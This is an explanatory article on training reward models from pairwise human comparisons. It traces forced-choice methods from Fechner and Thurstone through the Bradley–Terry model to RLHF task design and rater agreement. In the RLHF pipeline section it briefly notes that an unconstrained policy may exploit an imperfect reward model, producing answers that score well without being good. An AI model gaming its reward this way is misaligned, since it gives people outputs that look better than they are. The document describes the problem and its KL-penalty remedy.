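# Learning reward models from pairwise human comparisons

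## Forced-choice comparisons and reward models

Learning a reward model from pairwise comparisons is a way to train an AI system towards a goal that people can judge but cannot easily write down. A person looks at two outputs, such as two video clips of a simulated robot or two answers to the same question, and picks the better one. A reward model trained on many such choices gives any output a score meant to predict what people would pick. Further training then adjusts the system to produce higher-scoring outputs. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). It was central to turning language models, which begin as programs for continuing a text, into assistants that follow instructions.

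The choice between two options has a longer history in psychology, where the task is called a two-alternative forced choice (2AFC). A person must pick one option and may not answer "don't know". Psychologists developed the task to measure the senses, and it avoided a difficulty with asking people what they see or hear.

### A single trial

Suppose an experimenter wants to find the dimmest light a person can see. On each trial, a dim light appears at random at the top or bottom of a display, and the rater (the person who makes the comparisons) answers "top" or "bottom". A rater who saw nothing still has to guess, which is how *Forced Choice*, a teaching page from Hanover College, explains the method's name. When the light is invisible, guesses are right half the time. As the light gets brighter, the share of right answers rises towards 100%. The experimenter takes the brightness at which the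 share reaches some level in between, often about 75%, as the rater's threshold.

The two options can also come one after the other. In a two-interval forced choice, a light or tone occurs in one of two short intervals, and the rater says which one.

An experimenter could instead show one stimulus and ask whether the person noticed it. The answer would then depend on both how strong the sensation was and how strong a sensation the person requires before saying "yes". The second is called the criterion in signal detection theory, the standard mathematical account of such tasks. Someone with a low criterion says "yes" readily, and the experimenter cannot tell a low criterion from good eyesight using the "yes" answers alone. A general readiness to say "yes" is one kind of response bias, a tendency to favour an answer for reasons other than the evidence.

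The forced choice removes the effect of a person's bias towards "yes" or "no", as a simple example shows. Suppose each look at the display produces an internal response that varies randomly along a bell curve, and the light raises the average response by one standard deviation. A cautious person, who says "yes" only when the response is at least one standard deviation above the average for a blank display, reports a light on 50% of the trials that have one and 16% of those that don't. An eager person with equally good eyesight, who says "yes" to anything above the blank average, reports a light on 84% and 50% of those trials. In the 2AFC task, each trial produces one internal response for the top and one for the bottom, and each person picks the larger. This rule doesn't use a criterion, so both people are right about 76% of the time. Heeger explains in *Perception Lecture Notes* that a signal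 is always present in this task, so there is no bias towards "yes" to correct for.

Jones, Moore and colleagues (2015), in *The Role of Response Bias in Perceptual Learning*, measured response bias in inexperienced listeners. They asked whether the loudness of a sound fluctuated, and on half the trials it did not. The listeners favoured "yes" at first, and lost this bias only after about 1,200 practice trials. The researchers also looked for bias in two-alternative forced-choice (2AFC) tasks, partly by asking new listeners which of two identical tones was higher or louder, so that any pattern in the answers had to come from the listener. Across the forced-choice tasks, they found no constant preference for one response, but people did favour whichever response had been correct on earlier trials. In one of these tasks, the weakening of this habit accounted for at least 13% of the apparent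 improvement in hearing.

Two-alternative forced choice (2AFC) deals with the readiness to say "yes" but leaves other biases in place. Heeger mentions a bias towards the first interval or the left-hand side. Placing the options randomly stops this bias from systematically favouring one of them, but the bias still produces wrong answers.

### From lifted weights to rectangles

The method goes back to Gustav Theodor Fechner, a physicist and philosopher in Leipzig who in 1860 founded psychophysics, the study of how sensations depend on physical stimuli. In experiments he began in 1855, people lifted two weights and judged which was heavier. Fechner's reason for asking this, quoted in *The Do's and Don'ts of Psychophysical Methods for Interpretability of Psychometric Functions* (García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana, 2019), was that people can directly judge whether one sensation is stronger than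 another or equal to it, but not how many times stronger it is. A scale of sensation therefore has to be inferred from how often people get close comparisons right. Reward models rest on the same idea, but use formulas that Fechner did not have.

Fechner at first made people choose which of two weights was heavier, but he later discarded all of those experiments and let people say they were undecided. He counted each undecided answer as half right and half wrong. The undecided option remained common until signal detection theory, which has no place for it, became dominant in the twentieth century. Experimenters then went back to telling people to guess. García-Pérez and Alcalá-Quintana think that splitting undecided answers and forcing guesses are both mistakes, because each distorts the curve that relates answers to stimuli. Fechner also noticed that the order in which people lifted the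 weights changed the results by more than chance could explain, but he never found the cause.

Fechner later applied the method of choice, which he had used with weights, to beauty. In an 1866 essay, translated into English by Ortlieb, Kügel and Carbon (2020) in *Fechner (1866): The Aesthetic Association Principle*, he argued for an "aesthetics from below" that starts with what pleases people in particular cases instead of with a general concept of beauty. He tested Adolf Zeising's claim that the golden section, a ratio of about 1.62 to 1, is a universal law of beauty. *The golden ratio*, a sceptical review of the subject, recounts that Fechner laid out ten rectangles of different proportions and asked many people to pick the best and the worst. Of 347 responses, 35% went to the golden rectangle and about 20% to each of the two rectangles closest to it in proportion, and nobody called the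 golden rectangle the worst. People chose among ten rectangles, so this was not yet 2AFC, but their answers could no longer be checked with a ruler or balance.

The result does not hold up well as a general law. Nearly two thirds of the responses favoured some other rectangle, and Thorndike, an American psychologist who ran similar tests on college students, complained that discussion of the average tendency had hidden how widely individual judgements differed. In 1980 the psychologist Chris McManus showed people rectangles in pairs and found that the group as a whole had weak preferences, while individuals had strong, stable preferences that were very different from one another. An average over many raters can thus look like a shared taste that few of them have. More recently, *The golden ratio as an ecological affordance leading to aesthetic attractiveness* reported no significant preference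 for the ratio in plain geometric shapes, though it did find one for photographs of people.

### Detection, similarity and preference

The question determines what a rater's click is evidence of, even though the click looks the same whether the question was about a dim light or a rectangle.

In a detection task, the experimenter knows the right answer because they chose where to put the light. A rater who answers "top" when the light was at the bottom has made an error. The experimenter can measure each rater's reliability by counting these errors.

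Judgements of similarity have no answer key. In a triplet comparison, a rater may hear three sounds and say which of the last two is more like the first, or see three pictures and pick the odd one out. No instrument measures whether a clarinet sounds more like a violin or a trumpet, so the best available check is whether other raters agree. Where they do, the consensus can stand in for a right answer.

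For preferences, there may not even be a consensus. In *On "Preferences" and Preference Data*, a 2026 lecture on RLHF, Lambert shows two short poems about an optimistic goldfish, written by two chatbots, and asks which is better. Two readers can disagree without either being wrong. Such disagreement can arise because memories affect what people like, as Fechner's essay explains. He observed that people prefer the look of an orange to that of a yellow varnished ball of the same size, even though the ball is smoother and rounder, because the orange brings back everything they remember about oranges. Memories differ between people and change over time. As a child, Fechner was fond of the name Kunigunde until he met a disagreeable girl who had it.

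Many of the comparisons that AI developers collect reflect both factual correctness and the rater's taste. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give an example from a public dataset in which someone asks chatbots whether they know who the South African president is. One answers "Jacob Zuma". The other names Cyril Ramaphosa and suggests checking a recent source. The rater preferred the second answer, which was correct because Ramaphosa had replaced Zuma, but the rater may also have liked that it was fuller or more careful. The dataset records the question, the chosen answer and the rejected one, together called a preference pair, but not the rater's reasons.

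The usual way of fitting scores treats inconsistent answers as noise around one true value. This assumption is nearly accurate when people judge a dim light, but it is sometimes a bad one when they judge a poem.

### Reward model and policy

RLHF uses two trained models, a policy and a reward model. The policy is the system that developers want to improve. It takes in a situation and produces behaviour. For example, a robot's policy turns sensor readings into movements, and a chatbot's policy turns a prompt into text. The reward model takes a prompt and a response, or a stretch of robot movement, and returns a single number. This number estimates a latent score, an unobserved quantity that developers assume raters' choices depend on.

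The word "reward" comes from reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical reward and adjusts itself to get more of it. In an arcade game, the reward can be the score. Many tasks have no score, and for those the reward model supplies the reward.

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, used pairwise comparisons to teach a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips. The policy starts out moving the robot more or less at random. The computer shows a rater pairs of clips, each one or two seconds long, and the rater picks the clip that looks more like a backflip. The computer then fits the reward model to all the choices so far, so that the chosen clip in a pair tends to get the higher total predicted reward. Meanwhile, a reinforcement learning algorithm keeps changing the policy to raise the predicted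 reward. The changed policy produces new clips to compare, and the process repeats. After 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, the robot could do repeated backflips and land upright each time.

This was a relaxed form of 2AFC in which raters could also mark two clips as equally good. The researchers recorded a tie as half a vote for each clip, much as Fechner had done with his undecided cases. If a rater could not compare the clips at all, the researchers dropped the pair.

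For language models, the steps usually come one after another. Liu and colleagues describe the common sequence. Developers first train the model to imitate good answers written by people. Raters then compare pairs of the model's own answers to the same prompt, and developers fit a reward model to the choices. Finally, developers train the policy to earn a high reward, minus a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The penalty uses the KL divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Because the reward model is imperfect, an unconstrained policy may find answers that score well without being good. *CleanRM* (October 2026) still describes reward modelling followed by policy training as the standard pipeline. Newer one-stage methods, such as direct preference optimisation, train the policy on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

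### Goals that are easier to recognise than to write down

Comparisons are an indirect way to tell a machine what to do, so developers use a more direct method where one exists. If a program can check a mathematical answer or test a piece of code, the result can serve as the reward. Developers use comparisons for goals that a program can't check this way, such as a clear explanation or a kind tone.

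Christiano and colleagues give the example of training a robot to scramble an egg. Writing the reward by hand would require defining a well-scrambled egg as a function of the robot's sensor readings. An approximate definition is risky because the robot will optimise for the approximation, and OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* warns that a slightly wrong goal can lead to undesirable and even dangerous behaviour. Demonstrations are another option, but a person cannot easily show a machine with many joints and an inhuman body how to move, and well-written model answers are slow and expensive to produce. Comparisons are easier because the rater only has to recognise the better of two attempts, which people can often do long before they could produce either one. Christiano and colleagues also found that people compared clips more consistently than they scored them.

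People train a reward model instead of rewarding the policy directly because the policy may need thousands of hours of practice, more than anyone can watch. In the 2017 experiments, people gave feedback on less than 1% of what the system did, and the reward model extrapolated from their choices to the rest.

That arrangement raises the question of how few comparisons are enough for the extrapolation to be reasonably good. It also raises the question of what the fitted score fails to capture when, as Lambert points out, one number has to represent helpfulness, honesty, tone and length, and a policy is then trained to maximize that number.

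## How choices between pairs become scores

Suppose raters compare three answers to the same question, A, B and C, and make 30 comparisons of each pair. A beats B 20 times, B beats C 20 times and A beats C 24 times. These counts rank A first, B second and C third, but a reward has to be a number, and the counts alone do not show how far apart the answers are. Turning them into scores requires assuming a rule that links the margin (the difference between two latent scores) to the chance that a rater picks one answer over the other. In the 1920s, a psychologist based one such rule on the normal distribution, and a mathematician devised another for chess tournaments.

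### Thurstone's law

The American psychologist Louis Thurstone published the normal version in *A Law of Comparative Judgment* in 1927. The paper starts from the fact that people are inconsistent. A person who sees the same two samples of handwriting on different days may prefer a different one each time. Thurstone concluded that the impression a sample makes varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value, which is the sample's score S. The rater picks whichever sample makes the stronger impression at that moment.

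If the impressions follow normal distributions with standard deviations σ(A) and σ(B), the difference between them is also normal. Its mean is S(A) − S(B), and its variance is σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2rσ(A)σ(B), where r is the correlation between the two impressions. The rater picks A whenever the difference is above zero, so

P(A beats B) = Φ( (S(A) − S(B)) / √(σ(A)² + σ(B)² − 2rσ(A)σ(B)) ),

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z.

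The correlation can go either way. A rater in a generous mood thinks better of both samples, which makes r positive. An unusually fine sample can also make its neighbour look worse, which makes r negative. If every pair has its own correlation, there are always more unknowns than observed choice shares, so Thurstone set out five cases with different simplifying assumptions. The simplest, Case V, assumes that all impressions vary equally and independently. With their common standard deviation as the unit, the variance of the difference is 2, and

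P(A beats B) = Φ( (S(A) − S(B)) / √2 ).

Signal detection theory has the same formula for a 2AFC task. Its measure of sensitivity, d′ ("d prime"), is the number of standard deviations between the average internal responses with and without the signal. The proportion of correct answers is Φ(d′/√2). The dim light in the earlier example had a d′ of 1, which gives Φ(0.707), or 76%. A d′ of 2 gives 92%, the figure that *Discrimination of Gain Increments in Speech-Shaped Noises* takes from a textbook by Macmillan and Creelman.

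Thurstone's S does not require a physical stimulus. In *The Measurement of Value*, Thurstone later described the unit as frankly subjective but noted that the law still allows checks of internal consistency. The three answers provide one such check, because the distance from A to C must equal the sum of the distances from A to B and from B to C.

Case V can distort distances if impressions of some options vary more than impressions of others. *Equally Often Noticed Differences* gives an example with three samples of increasing quality, in which impressions of each sample vary 1.5 times as much as those of the one below. People prefer the middle sample to the worst 71% of the time, and the best to the middle equally often. Case V would therefore make the two gaps equal, but the gap between the best and middle samples is 1.5 times as wide as the gap between the middle and worst.

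The law applies most directly to one person who judges each pair several hundred times, as Thurstone wrote in *An Experimental Study of Nationality Preferences*. Pooling many people's judgements requires assuming that impressions are also normally distributed across the group. Thurstone thought this assumption was safe for handwriting unless prejudices for or against particular features split the group. McManus's results with rectangles suggest that such splits are not rare.

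### The Bradley–Terry model

Ernst Zermelo, a German mathematician best known for set theory, wanted to rate chess players who had not all met equally often, so that counting wins would be unfair. His 1928 paper gave each player a positive strength π and assumed that

P(A beats B) = π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)).

The statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published the same model in 1952, and it now carries their names. They did not cite Zermelo and may not have known of his paper, according to Glickman's *Introductory note to 1928*. Zermelo had tried the method on the New York chess tournament of 1924, and today's Elo chess ratings are based on the same model.

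Replacing each strength with its natural logarithm, s = log π, turns the formula into

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

This is the logistic function of the margin. A margin of 0 gives 50%, 1 gives 73%, 2 gives 88% and 3 gives 95%. *Was the Rasch model Almost the Zermelo model?* quotes a passage in which Bradley and Terry recommended comparing options on this logarithmic scale. A reward model's "score" normally means s, not π.

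Strengths of 4 for A, 2 for B and 1 for C fit the results exactly. With these strengths, A should beat B in 4/6 of their 30 comparisons, or 20. B should beat C in 2/3 of theirs, also 20 out of 30, and A should beat C in 4/5, or 24 out of 30. The scores are the natural logarithms of the strengths: 1.39, 0.69 and 0.

The example also shows that odds multiply, which is the model's central property. A is a two-to-one favourite over B, and B is the same over C, so A must be a four-to-one favourite over C. The statistician I. J. Good derived the whole model from this requirement in 1955. *The many routes to the ubiquitous Bradley-Terry model* (Hamilton, Tawn and Firth, 2023) collects his derivation and many others.

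### Gumbel noise and Luce's axiom

Zermelo asserted the formula without justifying it. One later justification assumes that impressions vary, as in Thurstone's model, but follow a Gumbel distribution, a lopsided bell curve that often describes the largest of many random quantities. An option with strength π then makes an impression weaker than x with probability exp(−π exp(−x)).

For A to win, its impression must take some value x while B's falls below x. The probability density of A's impression at x is π(A) exp(−x) exp(−π(A) exp(−x)). Multiplying this by the chance that B falls below x, adding up over all values of x, and writing t for exp(−x) gives

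P(A beats B) = ∫ π(A) exp(−(π(A) + π(B)) t) dt, for t from 0 to infinity,

which equals π(A) / (π(A) + π(B)).

Thompson and Singh offered a psychological interpretation of this in 1967. Suppose an impression results from many small stimuli. If the mind averages them, the impression is approximately normal, and Thurstone's model follows. If only the strongest one counts, the impression typically has a Gumbel distribution, and the Bradley–Terry model follows. A good fit to the Bradley–Terry model would not confirm this explanation, because Hamilton and colleagues show that impressions with an exponential distribution lead to exactly the same choice probabilities.

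The psychologist R. Duncan Luce took a different approach in 1959 and made an assumption about choices instead of impressions. Luce's choice axiom holds that the relative chances of choosing two options do not depend on what else is on offer. Formally, if S is a smaller set of options within a larger set T, then

P(i from S) = P(i from T) / (sum of P(k from T) over every k in S).

The Bradley–Terry model follows from the axiom if each option's strength is defined as its chance of being chosen from the full set of options. When S contains only two options, the axiom then becomes Zermelo's formula. In the example, a rater choosing among all three answers would pick A, B and C with probabilities 4/7, 2/7 and 1/7. If C is removed, the rater is still twice as likely to pick A as B.

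The axiom can give badly wrong predictions when two options are near-duplicates. In the standard example, a commuter is equally likely to drive or to take a red bus. The bus company then adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. If the commuter likes both buses equally, the axiom implies that the chance of driving falls from a half to a third, though the new bus should barely change it.

### Fitting scores to choices

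Fitting usually means finding the scores under which the observed choices would have been most probable. If the comparisons are independent, the probability of the whole record is the product of the probabilities of the individual choices. This product is the likelihood. Its logarithm is easier to work with:

log L = sum over all ordered pairs of w(i,j) × log P(i beats j),

where w(i,j) is the number of times option i beat option j. In the example, six terms make up the sum, such as 20 log P(A beats B) and 10 log P(B beats A).

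At the maximum, the slope of the log-likelihood with respect to every score is zero. For the Bradley–Terry model, the slope with respect to s(i) is the number of comparisons option i won minus its expected number of wins under the model. The best-fitting scores therefore make expected wins equal actual wins for every option. A won 44 of its 60 comparisons, B won 30 and C won 16, and strengths of 4, 2 and 1 reproduce all three totals.

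With real data, nobody can read the answer off like this. Zermelo's solution was to guess the strengths and improve them repeatedly with the rule

new π(i) = wins of i / (sum over j of n(i,j) / (π(i) + π(j))),

where n(i,j) is the number of comparisons between i and j. Starting from equal strengths in the example, the first round gives a ratio of 2.75 : 1.88 : 1 and the second gives 3.50 : 2.04 : 1, already fairly close to 4 : 2 : 1. The log-likelihood is concave in the scores, meaning that it has no false peaks, so a method that keeps climbing will not get stuck on the wrong answer.

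Zermelo's rule can be slow. Newman (2022) rearranged the same equations into a different update in *Efficient computation of rankings from pairwise comparisons*. On simulated tournaments with 1,000 players and 50,000 games, the new update needed about 12 rounds on average, compared with more than 1,200 for Zermelo's. However, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) warn in *Recent advances in the Bradley–Terry model* that Newman's method can fail to converge if it updates all the strengths at once instead of one by one.

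Another approach, used in Elo ratings, is to adjust the scores after each comparison. The winner's score goes up and the loser's goes down by a small step size multiplied by one minus the winner's predicted chance of winning, so an upset changes the scores much more than an expected result does. Reward models use the same likelihood, but training adjusts a neural network rather than a separate score for each response.

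Zermelo proved that when every pair has been compared equally often, the fitted scores put the options in the same order as their total wins, so ranking them doesn't require a model. A model is useful when some options have faced stronger opponents than others, or when the distances between options matter, as they do for a reward.

### Normal or logistic?

Thurstone's model fits the three answers almost as well as the Bradley–Terry model does. A share of 20 out of 30 corresponds to z = 0.431 on the normal curve, and two such steps add up to 0.861. Thurstone's Case V, fitted to the first two pairs, therefore predicts that A will beat C Φ(0.861) = 80.5% of the time, against 80% for Bradley–Terry. Over 30 comparisons, that is 24.2 expected wins against 24.0, and chance alone moves the count by about two wins in either direction. Even if the other two shares were known exactly, separating the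 predictions by two standard errors would take roughly 20,000 comparisons of A with C.

The curves do diverge when margins are large. If seven answers are ranked from best to worst and each has a two-thirds chance of beating the one below it, the Bradley–Terry model predicts that the worst will beat the best once in 65 comparisons, while Thurstone's predicts about once in 205. But the rate of such rare upsets is hard to measure, and a rater's inattention could account for many of them.

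Hamilton and colleagues report that the two models usually give very similar results in practice, so the choice between them is mostly a matter of convenience. The logistic form is slightly more convenient because it needs only an addition and a division once the strengths are known. The gap between A and B is 0.69 on the Bradley–Terry scale and 0.61 on Thurstone's, but neither number is more correct, because the fitted scores are in different units.

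### What comparisons leave open

Both models use only differences between scores. Adding 5 to every score leaves each margin, and so each predicted choice, unchanged. This is the same as multiplying every strength by the same number. Statisticians therefore have to choose a convention to fix the values. Zermelo made the strengths in his chess example add up to 100. Many modern users make the scores add up to zero. Newman points out that a player's strength is then the odds of beating an average player, whose strength is 1.

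An answer that scores zero can therefore still be good or bad, and all three answers in the example could be terrible. The problem is worse for language models if raters only compare answers to the same prompt, because adding a different constant to each prompt's scores then leaves the predicted choices unchanged. Fang and colleagues note that a shared scoring function can still learn from such disconnected comparisons. Even so, if an answer to one prompt scores 3 and an answer to another scores 1, raters have made no comparison that tests that difference.

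Sometimes the data do not determine a finite margin. If A had beaten B in all 30 comparisons, increasing the margin would always make this record more probable. Similarly, if every option in some group wins all of its comparisons with options outside the group, doubling the strengths in that group always raises the likelihood, as Hunter (2004) explains in *MM Algorithms for Generalized Bradley–Terry Models*. A finite, unique estimate exists only if, for every way of dividing the options into two groups, each group has at least one win against the other. The mathematician Lester Ford gave this condition in 1957. It is stricter than connectivity, which only requires comparisons that link the groups.

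Some researchers remove the items that cause the problem. Newman dropped three of 66 monkeys from a dataset of fights and threats for this reason. Another remedy is to add a mild prior assumption about the scores. Newman's version is equivalent to giving each player two imaginary games against an average opponent, one won and one lost. When A has beaten B 30 times out of 30, this lowers A's estimated chance of beating B from 100% to about 98%. The estimated scores are now finite, but their size depends partly on the imaginary games.

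### Ties, rankings and lapses

The simplest way to handle ties is to count half a win for each option, as in the backflip experiment. Zermelo suggested the equivalent method of counting every win and loss twice and each draw as one win and one loss. Glickman warns that this doubles the apparent amount of data, which makes the strengths look more precise than they are.

Other models give ties their own probability. Rao and Kupper (1967) assumed that a judge estimates the margin with some error and declares a tie if the estimate is closer to zero than a threshold, log θ. This gives

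P(A beats B) = π(A) / (π(A) + θπ(B)),

with the same formula in reverse for B, and the remaining probability goes to a tie. Davidson (1970) instead put the chances of a win for A, a win for B and a tie in the ratio π(A) : π(B) : θ√(π(A)π(B)). With θ = 2 in Rao and Kupper's model and θ = 1 in Davidson's, two equally strong options tie a third of the time in both. If one option is four times as strong, the tie rate falls to 22% under Rao and Kupper and 29% under Davidson. In either model a tie is evidence of a small margin, which an analyst loses by throwing ties away.

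Hunter also describes a model for home advantage in sport, which multiplies the home team's strength by a constant. The same constant can represent a rater's tendency to favour whichever option comes first.

The Plackett–Luce model is the usual extension to rankings of several options. It treats a ranking as a series of choices. The rater picks the best option, then the best of those left, and so on, each time with probabilities proportional to strength. For the three answers, the chance of the order A, B, C is 4/7 × 2/3, or 38%. The probabilities of the three orders that put A above B add up to 2/3, the chance that A wins a direct comparison. Adding independent Gumbel noise to each score produces the same probabilities. Analysts sometimes split a ranking into pairs instead, so that a ranking of four answers yields six pairs. This is convenient, but the six results come from one judgement,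 and the ordinary likelihood wrongly treats them as independent.

Hunter fitted the Plackett–Luce model to the 36 races of the 2002 NASCAR season, after removing four drivers who had finished last in every race they entered. A driver who entered only one race and came fourth got a score of 4.15, while another who averaged about twelfth place over all 36 races got 2.08. The one-race driver's score had a larger standard error, 1.57 against 1.05, and ranking drivers without accounting for this uncertainty would favor those who were lucky in their first few races.

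Raters also make mistakes that have nothing to do with the margin. They blink, get distracted or press the wrong button. A lapse model assumes that on a fraction λ of trials the rater picks at random:

P(A beats B) = λ/2 + (1 − λ) / (1 + exp(−(s(A) − s(B)))).

With a lapse rate of 4%, even a much worse option wins 2% of the time. Under the ordinary Bradley–Terry model, the wrong choice at a margin of 10 has a probability of about 1 in 22,000, so one careless click can pull the fitted scores much closer together. With the 4% lapse rate, the same click has a probability of about 1 in 50 and affects the scores far less. Estimating λ requires some pairs in which one option is clearly better, because on close pairs a random click can't be distinguished from a real difference of opinion.

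## Designing the comparison task

The design of the comparison task determines much of the later analysis. For example, an analyst cannot fit a model of ties if raters had no way to report them.

### The question and the permitted answers

A question such as "Which answer is better?" leaves each rater to decide how much accuracy, clarity and tone should count. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) studied why people disagree on hard judgements. Ten AI safety researchers judged research proposals written by a language model, then discussed their disagreements in pairs, and a language model sorted the transcripts by cause. Different weights on importance, tractability and novelty caused 21% of the disagreements. Different expectations, such as about whether a technique would carry over to new cases, caused 23%. Another 37% had more mundane causes: a researcher had misread the proposal or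 did not know of earlier work, the text was confusing, or it was unclear how far a proposal had to answer the prompt. Better texts and instructions might prevent many of the mundane disagreements, and stating in the question how much novelty should count might prevent some of those about weights. Neither change would make raters expect the same results from an untried technique.

A designer can also ask raters about each quality separately. In MultiPref, a public dataset of comparisons between chatbot answers, raters judged helpfulness, truthfulness and harmlessness, and also gave an overall preference. The separate judgments record some of the reasons for a choice, but each pair takes longer to judge.

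The task's designer must also decide whether to allow ties. With one rater per pair, a forced choice between two equal answers is recorded the same way as a clear preference. A tie button avoids this and can yield more information per response. Under Rao and Kupper's model, if two answers are equally good and raters call a tie a third of the time, 100 responses with a tie option provide as much information about the margin as 119 forced choices. However, this gain depends on everyone using the button in the same way, and the button brings back the problem of the criterion, because one person may say "tie" readily and another hardly ever, even if they see the same difference between the answers.

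"Equally good" and "can't tell" also need separate buttons, as in the backflip experiment. With a single button for both, pairs that nobody could judge would look like evidence of equal quality.

On many screens, annotators also rate how strongly they prefer one response. Lambert's textbook chapter *Preference Data* shows a five-point scale from strong preference for A to strong preference for B, with a tie in the middle, and an eight-point scale with no midpoint, which forces a choice. Developers who used the eight-point scale still reduced the ratings to a choice between A and B before training.

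The stated strength of a preference predicts whether other people will agree with it. In TASTE, researchers scored proposals from 1 to 5 and discussed their judgements. Researchers from outside the discussion agreed with 68% of the preferences that the scorers felt strongly confident about afterwards. Agreement was 83% when the two proposals' scores differed by at least two points, though this covered fewer than 20 pairs. In a larger set, which paired proposals written for different prompts, agreement rose similarly, from 64% to 79%.

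It has been harder to show that stated preference strength improves a reward model. In *ResponseRank*, Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025) used MultiPref's "slight" and "clear" labels to train reward models to give larger margins to stronger preferences. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a standard test of reward models, rose by 0.6 percentage points, which could easily be due to chance. They suggest that the labels are noisy and too unevenly distributed to be of much use.

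### Left and right

Randomly placing the answers on the left or right removes most of the error caused by raters favouring one side. Suppose raters would pick A over B two times in three without this bias, but choose the left-hand answer 60% of the time when two answers are equally good. If the bias multiplies the odds of choosing the left-hand answer by 1.5, as in Hunter's model of home advantage, A wins 75% of the time on the left and 57% on the right. Random placement gives an average of 66%, close to the unbiased 67%. If A came from a new model and always appeared on the left, the designer would record a 75% win rate and overestimate the model's advantage.

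Showing some pairs in both orders, to different raters, reveals how much the order affects their choices. Language models used as judges need the same check. Baig and colleagues found that swapping two proposals changed some models' stated preference by up to 25 percentage points, so they averaged over both orders.

### Comparing against scoring

A score from 0 to 100 can carry far more information than a choice between two options, and scores can be turned into a ranking. Asking for comparisons is only worthwhile, then, if people compare more accurately or more cheaply than they score. Shah, Parekh and colleagues (2014) tested this in *When is it Better to Compare than to Score?* using Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small jobs. They gave each of seven tasks to 100 workers, randomly assigning each worker a version that asked for either comparisons or numbers. They then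 converted the numbers into comparisons by checking which of two items a worker had scored higher. For taglines and search results, which have no correct answer, they counted disagreement between workers as error.

| Task | Error, comparing | Error, scoring | Median time, comparing | Median time, scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Areas of circles | 6% | 18% | 98 s | 181 s |
| Ages from photographs | 13% | 17% | 31 s | 70 s |
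| Distances between cities | 17% | 46% | 84 s | 305 s |
| Pitch of piano notes | 20% | 31% | 66 s | 134 s |
| Relevance of search results | 22% | 27% | 105 s | 185 s |
| Product taglines | 29% | 31% | 251 s | 342 s |
| Spelling mistakes | 40% | 46% | 144 s | 525 s |

In every task, people made fewer errors when comparing items than when scoring them. Shah and colleagues conclude that people don't compare two items by scoring each in their heads, since the error rates should then be about equal. The advantage of comparing was large for distances and very small for taglines, the task closest to judging a chatbot's prose.

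The difference in speed is smaller than it looks. *Two-Sample Testing on Ranked Preference Data and the Role of Modeling Assumptions* (2020) reanalyses six of the tasks, and its response counts imply that workers who compared items gave one answer for every two items, while workers who scored them gave one for each item. Per answer, comparing was faster for spelling mistakes (36 seconds against 66) and distances (10.5 against 19), about as fast for ages and piano notes, and slower for taglines (50 seconds against 34). The reanalysis also found stronger evidence of a difference between the two formats in the more subjective tasks. For matters of taste, scores and comparisons may be measuring partly different things, and there are no correct answers to check them against. The experiment also cannot show how often one person's comparisons contradict that person's own scores, because different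 people did the two versions.

Fewer errors per answer do not guarantee better final estimates. Shah and colleagues repeatedly drew five workers from each group and used their answers to estimate the true values on a common scale from −1 to 1. For distances, the mean squared error was 0.17 from comparisons and 0.33 from scores. The corresponding errors were 0.44 and 0.51 for piano notes, and 0.36 and 0.35 for spelling mistakes. Both of these differences were small compared with the variation between draws. Comparisons ordered the items more accurately in all three tasks.

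Their theory describes the same trade-off. If n scores are spread evenly over d items and have errors with standard deviation σ, the best achievable mean squared error per item is dσ²/n. Under Thurstone's model, the error from n comparisons scales the same way, except that σ is replaced by the noise of the comparisons and there is an extra factor that depends on how far apart the true scores are. This factor is large for widely spaced items, because the better one nearly always wins and little can be learned about the margin. *Estimation from Pairwise Comparisons* (2015), from the same project, concludes that the choice of format depends only on the noise levels and the range of scores, not on the number of items or answers. However, the 2014 bounds on the extra factor are at least 400,000-fold apart, so they prove that a threshold exists but can't be used to locate it. The researchers advise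 trying both formats on a few items with known answers. Preferences have no known answers, so designers have to rely on agreement between raters instead.

A designer who collects scores can still train on comparisons. In *Pointwise or Pairwise*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) ask whether a model trained on numerical rewards should predict each reward or the difference between two rewards for the same prompt. Suppose two answers to a hard prompt score 2 and 3, and two answers to an easy prompt score 6 and 7. A model that predicts differences only has to learn the one-point gaps, while a model that predicts scores must also learn the four-point gap between the prompts, which is useless for choosing between answers to one prompt.

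Learning from score differences works better than predicting the scores directly when prompts shift the scores in ways the model cannot represent. Direct prediction can work better when the model can represent the scores well and few pairs differ in the qualities that matter. In simulations with no shift between prompts, direct prediction did better in every instance with at least some informative pairs, but as the shift grew, learning from differences became the better method. Lee and colleagues also tested both methods with language models, training simple scorers on 800 prompts. Learning from differences did better once there were at least 64 scored answers per prompt. At 512 answers, it reduced the loss from picking inferior answers by 10% to 24%, depending on which of three existing reward models supplied the scores.

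The result separates two possible benefits of comparisons. Subtracting scores is enough to cancel out a prompt's difficulty or a rater's general severity, but getting the greater accuracy that Shah and colleagues measured requires asking people to compare answers. However, human raters are unlikely to score 64 answers to each prompt, and the theory covers numerical differences, not binary choices under the Bradley–Terry model.

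### Training and pay

Shah and colleagues accepted only workers with at least 100 approved jobs and a 95% approval rate, and paid 20 cents per task in either format. At the median completion times, workers earned $5.00 an hour for comparing spelling mistakes and $1.37 for counting them. The lower pay may have made those who counted less careful, which would exaggerate the advantage of comparing.

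Expert judgement costs far more. The TASTE researchers had between six months and four years of experience in the field and received professional rates. For each group of five prompts, four researchers each spent 90 minutes working alone and 60 minutes in discussion. The 45 prompts took 90 hours of expert time and produced a benchmark of 92 pairs.

Commercial projects train raters over the course of the contract. Lambert describes a small project, worth about $500,000, in which a data company delivers comparisons weekly for six weeks. The first weeks are for calibrating the instructions, and the buyer expects to throw away more of the early batches than of later ones. Designers also have to decide whether the person who wrote a prompt should choose between the answers, since people may reward a model for agreeing with them.

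### Agreement and the best possible accuracy

Ouyang and colleagues reported in 2022 that the raters who produced the training data for InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model from OpenAI, agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Raters who had produced none of that data agreed with one another 77% of the time.

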